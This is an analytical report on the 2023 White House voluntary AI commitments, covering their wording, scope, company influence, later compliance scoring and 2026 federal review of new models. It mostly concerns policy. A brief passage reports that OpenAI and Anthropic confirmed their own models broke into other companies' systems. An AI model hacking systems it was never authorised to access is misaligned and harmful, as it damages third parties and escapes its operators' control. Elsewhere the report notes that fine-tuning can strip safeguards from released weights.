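- **Telling people they are talking to a machine.** Microsoft had already promised this, and IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for it at the hearing where Altman testified. It would have helped with chatbots, whose text the watermarking pledge does not cover.
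- **Adopting the NIST framework.** Microsoft promised to implement it, while the pledges only mention it as an example.
- **Access for researchers.** Microsoft offered academics more access to its models. The pledges provide for outside testers but give researchers no general right of access.

Each of these had at least one signatory's public support. They were most likely left out because all seven companies had to agree. The New York Times called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator", and the comparison with the May and June papers mostly supports this. The red-teaming pledge is an exception because it goes beyond what Microsoft had offered on its own. Microsoft's independent experts could have been its own employees from another team, while the pledge calls for external testing and lists specific dangers.

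Besides omitting training data, the pledges contain nothing like another part of the officials' own programme, the *Blueprint*'s principle that people should be able to turn to a human instead of an automated system. That principle mostly concerns the employers, banks and agencies that use AI, so it would have been an odd fit for an agreement with developers.

### Meta and the release of Llama 2

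Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, three days before the announcement. Anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses, could download the weights and build on them. Microsoft was Meta's partner for the launch. A week later, Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but without Meta.

The pledge on model weights covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a company can end the duty by releasing them. In the fact sheet, the White House added that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta had clearly intended to release Llama 2, and neither document explains what considering the risks would involve.

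Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the seven companies had failed to agree on open release. Supporters argue that outsiders can inspect an open model and help make it safer. Critics respond that anyone can remove the safeguards, and that a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Companies also have commercial reasons to take either side, since one that sells access to a model loses money by giving it away, while one that earns money from advertising may gain if others build on its technology.

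Meta may have insisted on the word "unreleased", but the wording doesn't establish that it did. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also published the weights of some smaller models, and none of them would have wanted a rule against doing so again. A drafter thinking only about theft would also have written much the same thing, because weights that anyone can download for free don't need protection from theft.

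Most of the pledges would not have covered Llama 2 in any case. Where they apply to particular models, they cover only those beyond the existing frontier, and Llama 2 was less capable than GPT-4. Meta had nonetheless taken some of the steps in the pledges. Its paper on the model described red-teaming by more than 350 people, including outside contractors, and reported results on bias and safety.

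### Each company's influence

**Microsoft** has the best-documented role. It made written offers to the White House within three weeks of the May meeting, and the July text contains versions of several of them, including independent testing and public reports. Microsoft therefore probably influenced the content, but we can't confidently attribute any clause to it. Smith credited the administration on 21 July, praising "the White House's commitments" and its speed.

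**OpenAI** probably influenced the text too. It had the most developed public practice on red-teaming and reporting, and it endorsed voluntary commitments during the talks. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes the process as "coordinated by the White House" and quotes Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, as saying that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. Her description fits a text based on what companies already did, but she did not say who had proposed what.

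**Google** probably influenced the pledge on sharing information and perhaps the one on bounties. The evidence is that the forum it proposed in May covered many of the subjects that later appeared in the pledges. Walker's statement on the day of the announcement adds no evidence of this influence. He placed the pledges alongside work by the G7 and the OECD, and said that Google designed its systems to be "responsible from the start".

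**Anthropic** probably influenced the testing pledge, given its expertise and its presence from the first meeting. In *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the company described its proposals to NTIA as some of its "core AI policy proposals", but the strongest of them are missing from the pledges. Clark's best-documented connection to the text is indirect, through the paper on extreme risks that he wrote with researchers from rival companies and elsewhere. Neither that paper nor Anthropic's June statements describe the company's talks with the White House.

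The influence of Amazon, Meta and Inflection is unknown. All three joined after the May meeting. The wording on weights and voices would have suited Meta and Amazon, but that is not evidence that they asked for it. Clegg's statement for Meta gives no detail about the negotiations.

Inflection's Suleyman spoke more freely about the commitments than about how they were negotiated. He called the announcement a "small but positive first step" in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. In September he told the Financial Times that the United States should require buyers of Nvidia's chips to accept "at least the voluntary commitments", and probably more, as Gordon (2023) reported in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’*. He called the odds of Congress passing a law "very low".

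## The final wording and the announcement of 21 July 2023

The final text is three pages long. Its introduction sets out the duties the White House thinks AI companies have. A few general sentences then determine which models a company had to test, how long its promises last and what would end them. The eight pledges follow.

### Which models the pledges covered

The scope clause limits pledges that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model had to exceed. The five pledges on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, marking AI-made content and public reports refer to models or systems "in scope". The pledges on sharing information, research and social problems, which are the hardest to break, do not, so they applied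 from the first day.

A model already available in July 2023 therefore did not have to be red-teamed. GPT-4 is on the list, and Llama 2 was less capable than GPT-4. The pledge's heading refers to "models or systems", but the duty underneath covers only "major public releases of new models within scope". A company did not have to test a new model that was no better overall than GPT-4, a new product built on GPT-4, or a far more powerful model that it used only internally.

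Nobody defined "overall more powerful", and the word "overall" leaves out specialised systems. In the CNAS notes on the announcement, research assistant Caleb Withers recalled that scientists had turned a generative tool for discovering medicines into one that found thousands of potential chemical weapons. The red-teaming pledge lists chemical weapons as a danger, but it probably would not cover such a tool, because the tool cannot write an essay or a computer program.

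The word "current" is ambiguous too. If it means July 2023, the commitments would cover more and more models as the technology improved. If it means the time of each model's release, they would cover only models that took the lead when released, and a company that always stayed slightly behind would never have to test anything. The named models favour the first reading, but a company could argue for the second.

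All seven companies benefited from not having to test products already in use. Amazon, Meta and Inflection gained most, because they could improve their models considerably before passing GPT-4. OpenAI was likely to come under the pledges early, though it had the least to change. Microsoft's position was unusual because many of its products ran on OpenAI's models. In a separate list of commitments dated 19 July, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it would refer cloud customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results for those models. It promised outside testing before releasing any highly capable model it trained itself.

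There was a reasonable case for the limit. Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS, thought the seven companies included most of those able to build frontier systems. Far more organisations could build narrower systems, and he thought it nearly impossible to get promises from all of them.

The list of models also helps to date the text. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, so someone added that model in the ten days before the announcement, unless Anthropic had told the drafters about it in advance. The list does not seem to be a careful ranking, since it includes Titan, which Amazon was still offering only in a limited preview.

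### How long the pledges last and how they fit the law

According to the expiry clause, companies "intend" the pledges to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, which is weaker than promising to keep them until then. The text also has no procedure for leaving, so a company that changed its mind would not have to tell anyone.

New regulations could end the pledges even if they were less strict. A law that covered much the same issues but required only a short safety report might end a promise of external red-teaming. The clause also does not specify a country. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and cover testing, documentation and security, so a company could argue that its pledges have lapsed. Officials could reply that a White House document obviously meant American regulations.

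The clause protected all seven companies from having to satisfy both a law and an older promise on the same subject. Companies that expected a mild federal law had the most to gain. The clause also suited the White House, which was presenting the pledges as a step toward legislation.

The text describes the pledges as "consistent with existing laws and regulations". This made clear that companies could keep doing anything lawful that the pledges leave out, such as training models on data they did not disclose. The wording was probably most welcome to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were about to found a joint forum and had reason to worry about antitrust law. It could reassure them, but it did not protect any company from lawsuits, because a White House statement does not bind a court.

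Another sentence allowed companies to make additional commitments. Microsoft's own list has 14, some of which overlap with the joint pledges. The list also includes steps that the joint text does not require, such as encrypting model weights in storage and in transit "where applicable" and writing a safety plan before training a highly capable model.

### No named auditors, deadlines or penalties

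The red-teaming pledge calls for "independent domain experts" but leaves each company to choose them. It sets no minimum number of testers or hours. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that outsiders might test an early version of a model that the company then changes before release. Bloomberg Government reported that companies did not need an outside group's approval to release a model.

The lack of deadlines matters most for the watermarking pledge. It covers systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so a company can release unmarked images for as long as it takes to develop a watermark.

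Some of the companies were willing to accept dates. According to Microsoft's list, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to work with the White House on a forum that would recommend safety standards, and to report their progress to the White House at the end of 2023. The standards were to be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties". These four companies had attended the May meeting, so they may have agreed to this before the other three joined. Alternatively, the other three may have declined it. The text that all seven accepted includes neither the date nor the requirement for independent evaluation.

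Several pledges are also weakly worded. Companies "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. They commit to publishing reports on new models, but the contents are listed only as what the reports "should" include, and a company may leave out tests of dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous, but the company alone decides when it applies.

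The text contains no penalties, which left consumer protection law as the most likely way to enforce it. Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove they had kept a pledge, especially on security, where he saw a big difference between doing something on paper and doing it well enough. The vague wording helped companies that had done little safety work more than it helped OpenAI or Microsoft, which might have benefited from rules that made their rivals spend as much on safety as they did.

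### Where the White House promised more

The White House fact sheet and Biden's speech described the pledges more broadly than the text itself.

| Subject | The text | The public description |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Major public releases of new models beyond the frontier | Companies test "their AI systems before their release" (fact sheet) |
| Test results | Reports on those models, with an exception for dangerous details | "making the results of these assessments public" (Biden) |
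| AI-made content | Marks on sound and images from later systems in scope | Users know "when content is AI generated" (fact sheet) |
| Bias | Priority for research | "rooting out bias and discrimination" (Biden) |
| Work | Support for education and training | Investment in education and "new jobs" (Biden) |
| Releasing model weights | No rule | Only when intended and "when security risks are considered" (fact sheet) |

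The difference on testing affects a model weaker than GPT-4 launched in August 2023. A reader of the fact sheet would have expected the company to test that model before release, but the text did not require it. The difference does not affect GPT-4, which had already been released.

The scope clause excluded every model that had been released by 21 July, but the fact sheet does not mention the clause. Neither does the New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, which describes the companies as agreeing to security testing of "their AI products". Biden told his audience that the companies would implement the pledges "immediately" and called them "real" and "concrete", according to the White House transcript.

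The White House published the full text, specialists found the limit within days, and Amazon included it in its own announcement, so the omission was not concealment. A short summary has to leave things out, and the fact sheet also omits some of the most demanding details, such as tests for self-replication and tools for detecting a company's own AI-made content. But it could have included the words "future, more powerful" in the sentence on testing.

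The fact sheet goes further than the text on model weights but still requires little of companies. Paul Scharre of CNAS called its wording "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments". He noted that an uncensored version of one of the Llama 2 models had appeared online a day after Meta released them. Fist explained that users can undo a developer's safeguards by fine-tuning a model, or training it further on new examples. A company could therefore test a model as promised, then publish the weights and lose control of the safeguards it had tested. Meta gained most from the lack of a rule because it had built its strategy on releasing weights.

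### How the wording changed in September

The eight companies that joined on 12 September accepted pledges with the same headings but revised text. The scope clause in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* no longer lists any models and instead covers generative models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

The September wording was stricter for companies behind the frontier. Under the July wording, Cohere could have replaced its best model with a better one and had no duty to red-team it unless it surpassed GPT-4. The September wording made Cohere's own best model the threshold. The change would have made little difference to OpenAI's language models, since its best model was also the industry's best. Neither version covered a new model that was cheaper but no more capable than a company's best one.

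Other changes made the text looser. A new sentence recognised that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" depending on their roles in developing and using AI. Companies now had to pay attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing also had to be consistent with privacy law and "contractual obligations".

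The new signatories probably explain much of this. They included Nvidia, known mainly for its chips, and Palantir, Salesforce and IBM, which sell software and services to businesses and governments. Such companies often handle customers' confidential data under contract. They would also have had reason to question whether a tool for writing sales emails needed a test for radiological weapons. No source shows which company, if any, requested a change.

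The revision shows that officials did not regard the July text as finished and were prepared both to close a gap and to add exceptions. It is unclear whether the first seven companies also accepted the September wording. If they did not, Meta and Cohere had agreed to different terms, although the White House presented their commitments as the same.

### The event in the Roosevelt Room

David Smith (2023) wrote in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* that a reporter at the announcement jokingly asked the executives whether they were real or AI, and that Biden then walked in and said, "I'm the AI." Biden spoke for about five and a half minutes. Harris was travelling to Florida.

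Anthropic, Inflection and Amazon's cloud business sent their chief executives, and the other companies sent executives with "president" in their titles. The White House's list for reporters described Walker and Clegg as the presidents of Google and Meta, but both were presidents of global affairs, a job dealing with governments and public policy rather than building AI. Biden told the room that "most" of the leaders he and Harris had met in May were back, though only Amodei was.

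It is unclear whether anyone signed anything. Neither the pool reports nor the transcript describes a signing, and the published text has no signatures. A week later, however, Amazon wrote that it had "signed voluntary commitments" at the White House. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* has the looser phrase "signed up to". The executives could have signed a copy at their private meeting after the speech, or Amazon may have meant only that it had agreed. A signature would probably make little difference to enforcement, because a company can deceive consumers by breaking a public promise whether or not it signed it.

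Biden left without answering a question from NBC's Kelly O'Donnell about China's hacking of cabinet officials. The New York Times reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into American officials' email after somehow obtaining a key held by Microsoft, one of its most closely guarded pieces of code. In the pledge on weights, companies promised insider-threat programmes consistent with the protection they gave their most valuable secrets, a standard that had just proved too low for Microsoft in one important case.

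### What the companies told the public

Amazon was the most open about the limits. It called the pledges "forward-looking" and explained that they applied to future models more powerful than any already released. OpenAI reprinted the full text of the pledges, including the scope clause.

Inflection went further than the agreed text in some places. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) says the agreement is about "the very largest AI models", but also promises to "red-team everything". The company promised to share key findings about dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments, whereas the companies jointly pledged to work toward sharing them. Inflection also wanted a law against using AI and chatbots in electioneering, which the pledges do not cover.

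Google's *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* mostly described what the company already did, including its flood forecasts, its security framework and its recently expanded rewards for people who find flaws. Google also promised to add watermarking "soon" to its latest generative models, which was more definite than the pledge. It wrote that it was proud to join other leading AI companies but did not mention the White House. By contrast, Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* said the administration had "crafted" the pledges.

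In a statement emailed to reporters and quoted in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Pledge AI Safety and Security at White House*, Anthropic called on all AI companies to join "a race for AI safety" and promised plans within weeks on cybersecurity, red-teaming and "responsible scaling". In September, Anthropic published a policy under that name, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Clegg's statement for Meta was brief and gave no examples of what the company would do.

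These statements suggest that the companies understood the commitments differently. Amazon described the promises as being about future models, while Google wrote mainly about existing products.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

The most thorough test of the pledges, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen signatories on what they had made public by 31 December 2024. It divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per pledge. The pledge on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

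Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, 480 scores in all, and had to give a source and a quotation for each score. They used only material the companies had released, not leaks or press reports. A company received one point if this material was sufficient evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

A zero therefore means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only the pledge on public reports required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company might have excellent security for its weights but not disclose it, to avoid helping attackers.

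The average score was 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in its main text. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The original seven companies averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Inflection, at 36.7%, scored far below the rest of the original seven.

Weight security had the lowest average score of any pledge. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the main text. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company met all three indicators, so the other five could have scored at most 10 of 48 points, or 21%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two points each. If Amazon and Google scored one each,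 the total is 8 of 48, or 17%.

Some of the zeros may be due to secrecy or to the nature of a company's business. Meta published the weights of its main models, and the pledge covers only unreleased ones. Some of the other companies hardly developed models at all. The researchers handled a similar problem differently when scoring the watermarking pledge. Companies without audio or visual models could receive full credit because they had nothing to watermark. The average score for that pledge was 92.2%, or 83.9% among the eight companies with such models. The gap between the watermarking and weight security scores is therefore partly a result of the scoring method.

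The bounty scores are stronger evidence of neglect. Eight companies scored zero on that pledge, and the average was 34.4%. A company has little reason to hide a reward for finding flaws, since the reward works only if outsiders know about it.

Even there, a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The researchers scored each company's main model as of December 2024, whether or not it was more powerful than the models on the July list. A company whose models were still weaker than GPT-4 could therefore score zero on bounties and weight security without breaking either pledge under the original scope clause.

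The scoring is also direct evidence that the wording was vague. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, compared with about 50% if both had chosen yes or no at random. They attributed many of their disagreements to ambiguous pledges and uncertainty about how these applied to each company. All the researchers then discussed and settled the disputed scores.

Companies also interpreted the pledges in their own favour. Meta claimed to have met the pledge on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic published a page listing what it had done on each of its commitments. The researchers praised the format but did not take it as proof that Anthropic had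 met every indicator.

None of this can show how much the pledges changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody scored the companies in July 2023. OpenAI was already testing its models and publishing reports before it made any pledge, so some of its points are for things it already did. Wang and colleagues suggested that future commitments require each company to report after six months on what it had done, partly so that the public could tell new measures from old ones.

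## Whether the government pressed the companies or the companies wrote their own rules

Journalists, campaigners and politicians have described the talks very differently. Some say the White House forced the commitments on the companies. Others say the companies in effect wrote their own rules, or that the promises required so little that nobody needed to force anything. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can give in to pressure from a president and still help write the commitments and make sure they require little.

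### Pressure from the White House

On 21 July 2023, the New York Times said in its headline that Biden had pressured the companies, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the story with "after pressure from White House" in its own headline. But the article does not describe any pressure. It mentions no threat and no company that held out, and the three companies it quotes all spoke well of the announcement.

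Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, made a fuller case the following month. Both had worked on the economics of the internet at the conservative Hudson Institute. They pointed out that willing companies could have signed a pledge from their own offices, and that American businesses make agreements every day without the White House. In their view, the administration wanted to regulate AI but had no law that let it, so it used a "voluntary" agreement instead. They thought officials might have made concessions to some companies and threatened to act against any that refused, but gave no example of either.

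The White House organised the talks, as OpenAI and Microsoft both said. The executives' trip to Washington is much weaker evidence of government pressure, because executives have their own reasons to stand beside a president who is praising their sense of responsibility.

A better argument for pressure is that large technology companies need a lot from the government. Federal agencies buy software, review mergers and investigate consumer complaints. Harris had said after the May meeting that she and Biden were ready to support new laws. In July, the same month OpenAI made its promises at the White House, the Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into the company, according to Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*. Company lawyers could take all of this into account even if no official mentioned it.

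There is no public evidence that officials used any of this in the talks. The commission was an independent agency, and nobody has linked its investigation to the pledges. New laws were also a weak threat against companies that were publicly asking for them, although a company may want regulation it expects to shape and still fear regulation it can't. Officials would also have found it hard to threaten companies with powers the White House said it lacked. Zients told Axios that Congress would have to provide "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable".

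Furchtgott-Roth and Arner did find one possible threat. An unnamed FTC official had told the Washington Post that breaking the pledges might count as a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. They objected that the FTC was not a party to the agreement and had no authority over its subject. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal analysis from four days after the announcement, argued instead that the FTC could enforce the pledges, since it does not need to be a party to an agreement to act on a broken public promise.

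But only companies that accepted the pledges faced this risk, since a company that refused would have had no promise to break. The prospect of enforcement gave companies a reason to refuse or to insist on vague wording, so it cannot explain why they agreed.

Elon Musk's company xAI did not sign the commitments, although Musk had discussed AI with officials, and there is no public evidence that officials punished the company for this. This is only weak evidence against the view that the government pressed the companies, because nobody has said whether officials asked xAI to sign.

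### Jawboning and the House inquiry

Jawboning is informal government pressure on private firms to do what the law does not require. Much of it is legal. AEI's *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* explains that officials may try to persuade a business to suppress speech they dislike, but violate the First Amendment when they coerce the business, typically by threatening adverse consequences. Testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee makes a similar distinction.

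The line is hard to apply. Lakier (2026), writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, calls this area of law contested and traces it to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 Supreme Court case. A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but its letters mentioned that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited the distributor to ask what he had done in response. The Court held the scheme unconstitutional.

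White House staff therefore could have coerced the companies without any formal power over them. But the coercion in Rhode Island came from the prospect of prosecution, and the public record of the 2023 talks contains nothing comparable to the police visits there. Most of the pledges also have little to do with speech. A company might have a First Amendment complaint about a demand to label its images, but it would be unlikely to have one about a request to guard its model weights or pay people who find flaws.

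Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee were mainly concerned with speech. In a December 2024 staff report, they alleged that the Biden administration had tried to control AI to suppress speech. On 13 March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to AI companies for information on what the committee calls "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure". The recipients included Adobe and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Adobe and Google had both accepted the commitments. A request for information is not evidence that the pressure took place, but the companies have their own correspondence with the White House, so full answers could show whether any official made a threat.

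### Rules the companies helped to write

Nonnecke, who expected little from the commitments, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help "essentially develop the test by which they will be graded". She also cited recent cuts to their trust and safety teams as a reason for scepticism. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suggested that the vague wording might show what the companies had been willing to accept. "We really shouldn't have the government compromising with companies," she said.

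The drafting reportedly began with the companies' own ideas, which supports the view that they wrote their own rules. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that executives "should not be leading the conversation" when they had a financial stake in it, though she did not object to hearing from them.

Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, complained of a "glaring lack of academic and civil society involvement" in shaping the text. She was not a neutral observer, because she was a vice president at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and competes with Google and Microsoft. She also wanted "mission oriented corporations" included, a description that fits Mozilla. NPR reported that the White House had been holding listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, but no source shows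 that anyone at those sessions saw a draft, which is the kind of involvement Griffin meant.

The pledges have the same gap. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, policy analysts Morar and Trivedi (2023) noted that the companies would consult civil society only while developing safety standards, and only at their own discretion. The pledges on public trust do not mention such consultation, though the analysts thought it essential there. They wanted advocates and academics to help create the standards, and independent auditors to check the results.

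Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms could "game it to benefit them" while newcomers had no say. Economists worry about regulatory capture partly because a rule that every company must follow can cost a start-up far more, relative to its size, than it costs Microsoft.

The July text did little to keep out new competitors. It applied only to companies that accepted it, and its scope clause exempted models weaker than GPT-4. Menaldo's warning applies better to later laws built on the pledges, but the executive order required reports only above an amount of computing that few start-ups could afford. Licensing, which Microsoft and OpenAI had supported, would have kept out rivals much more effectively.

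Companies can also shape which dangers a rule addresses. Bender suspected they had done so with the red-teaming pledge, which commits companies to studying how models use tools and whether models can copy themselves. She said it did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She blamed hype about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, and suggested that Nvidia and IBM might be absent because they did not share that enthusiasm. Both companies accepted the pledges seven weeks later.

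The danger from tools also proved real, though the companies may have had selfish reasons to talk about such risks in 2023. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Fortune).

### Senator Cruz's letters and Buchanan's hiring

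Senator Ted Cruz of Texas suspected that companies were influencing policy from inside the government. In July 2024, as the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. He wanted to know how agencies had completed the executive order's early tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He thought they might have borrowed staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government.

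In the letter to the science foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz named two wealthy donors: Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder who, according to a press report, was paying the salaries of AI staff in several agencies. Cruz concluded that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". But he also used the letter to ask for the names, duties and employers of the staff concerned, so he was still looking for much of the evidence he needed to show this.

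The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that in September Senator Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asking him to explain RAND's part in drafting the executive order. The letters to the science foundation and RAND were about an order that Biden signed three months after the pledges, so they are not evidence about the July text.

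The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that, according to documents from a public records request, Matheny hired Buchanan under the same act while serving in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. Matheny had founded CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Buchanan ran a project on cybersecurity and AI. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021.

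Anthropic is therefore connected to Buchanan through an investor, a foundation and a university. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the documents show that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. This weakens the connection, because taxpayers, rather than Moskovitz, ultimately paid for his work.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The article also acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. These points are a fair defence against the charge that donors gave orders, but they don't answer the milder concern that rich people's money influences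 which experts are available when a president needs one. Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic into his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

The article does not show how the 2023 pledges were written. Its main example of Buchanan's influence is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later defended. Buchanan became special adviser on AI only after work on the commitments had begun, and the text omits Anthropic's most demanding proposals, such as halting the release of a dangerous model. If he was there to advance Anthropic's programme, he got little of it into the commitments, although six other companies also had to agree.

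### Promises that cost little

The companies may have agreed because the commitments were easy to meet, rather than because the government pressed them or let them write their own rules. Experts told the New York Times that the pledges already matched the companies' practice, and the newspaper added that the pledges would not restrain the companies' plans.

According to the Times, the companies wanted to "forestall, or shape" regulation by policing themselves, and to show that they were taking the technology seriously. The newspaper also reported that the European Union's coming law had prompted many of them to encourage American rules.

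The companies more plausibly aimed to shape regulation than to avoid it. Several signatories were asking Congress for laws at the time, and the Times wrote that the agreement was unlikely to slow legislation. Using the pledges to avoid regulation would also have been risky because, as Morar and Trivedi warned, toothless self-regulation might anger Congress and lead to badly designed laws.

The pledges may have required little of the White House as well. Bender thought officials felt stymied by a divided Congress and wanted "to look like they're doing something". This is too harsh, since the administration issued a binding order three months later, but it fits the public descriptions of the pledges, which were broader than the text.

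Prabhakar's comments in August 2023 suggest a different reason why the promises were modest. In an interview that Fortune published, an Associated Press reporter asked her which commitments had been harder to get and where the friction lay. She did not name any, and answered with her point about the limits the market sets.

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model, and a month of extra testing would make both models safer. If only one company waits, it loses customers to the other, so each might refuse to delay alone but welcome a rule that bound them both. A joint pledge can solve this problem if each company can see that the other is keeping it. The July pledges set no minimum period of testing and gave companies no way to check on one another, so both would still have the same reason to hurry. Prabhakar's point helps explain why companies that meant well would accept a joint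 promise, and why this one could have only a limited effect.

A promise can be easy to make because a company already does what it promises, or because nobody will check. OpenAI was already doing much of what it promised. But even the original seven companies missed many points in the 2025 scoring of their public evidence. Secrecy may explain some of the gaps. Others suggest that the companies had promised things that were not yet standard practice, and that they faced few consequences for being slow.

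### The 2026 talks on government review of new models

The Trump administration's talks with AI companies in 2026 also produced a voluntary agreement. The talks began after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government early access to such models.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly told him that some people in the industry feared voluntary review would become licensing. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that,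 as Lawfare reported, cut the proposed 90 days of early access to a maximum of 30.

Up to this point the industry seemed to be in the stronger position, and Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that the administration's policy went no further than voluntary measures. That soon changed when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, taking them off the market. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" but was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

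The companies were also helping write the detailed framework that the order required. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three submitted joint edits. The office then invited companies to the White House on 4 August to review what The Information called the completed version. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and smaller companies also attended.

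Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration decided not to publish it. One of her sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. The framework appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. Some developers of these models feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval. Menaldo had predicted a similar harm to newcomers in 2023.

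People with very different politics concluded that this was licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, argued that the action against Anthropic was an "implicit threat" to every other developer, although it accepted that the action might have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the testing programme a de facto system of involuntary approval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research institute, told Nolan that the result would likely be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what Biden had done.

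| | 2023 commitments | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' part in the text | Sent ideas and discussed a draft, by Politico Magazine's account | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly submitted joint edits |
| Final text | Public | Secret |
| Legal action against a company during the talks | The FTC investigated OpenAI, with no known link to the pledges | Export controls on Anthropic's models |
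| What companies offered | Eight broad promises | Up to 30 days' government access before release |

In 2026, the same companies edited the draft and had reason to fear the officials who sent it, so evidence that companies helped write the 2023 text does not rule out government pressure. The 2026 case also shows that coercion on this scale is hard to hide. It involved an official act, a delayed product and a chief executive complaining in public, and nothing similar is known from the 2023 talks.

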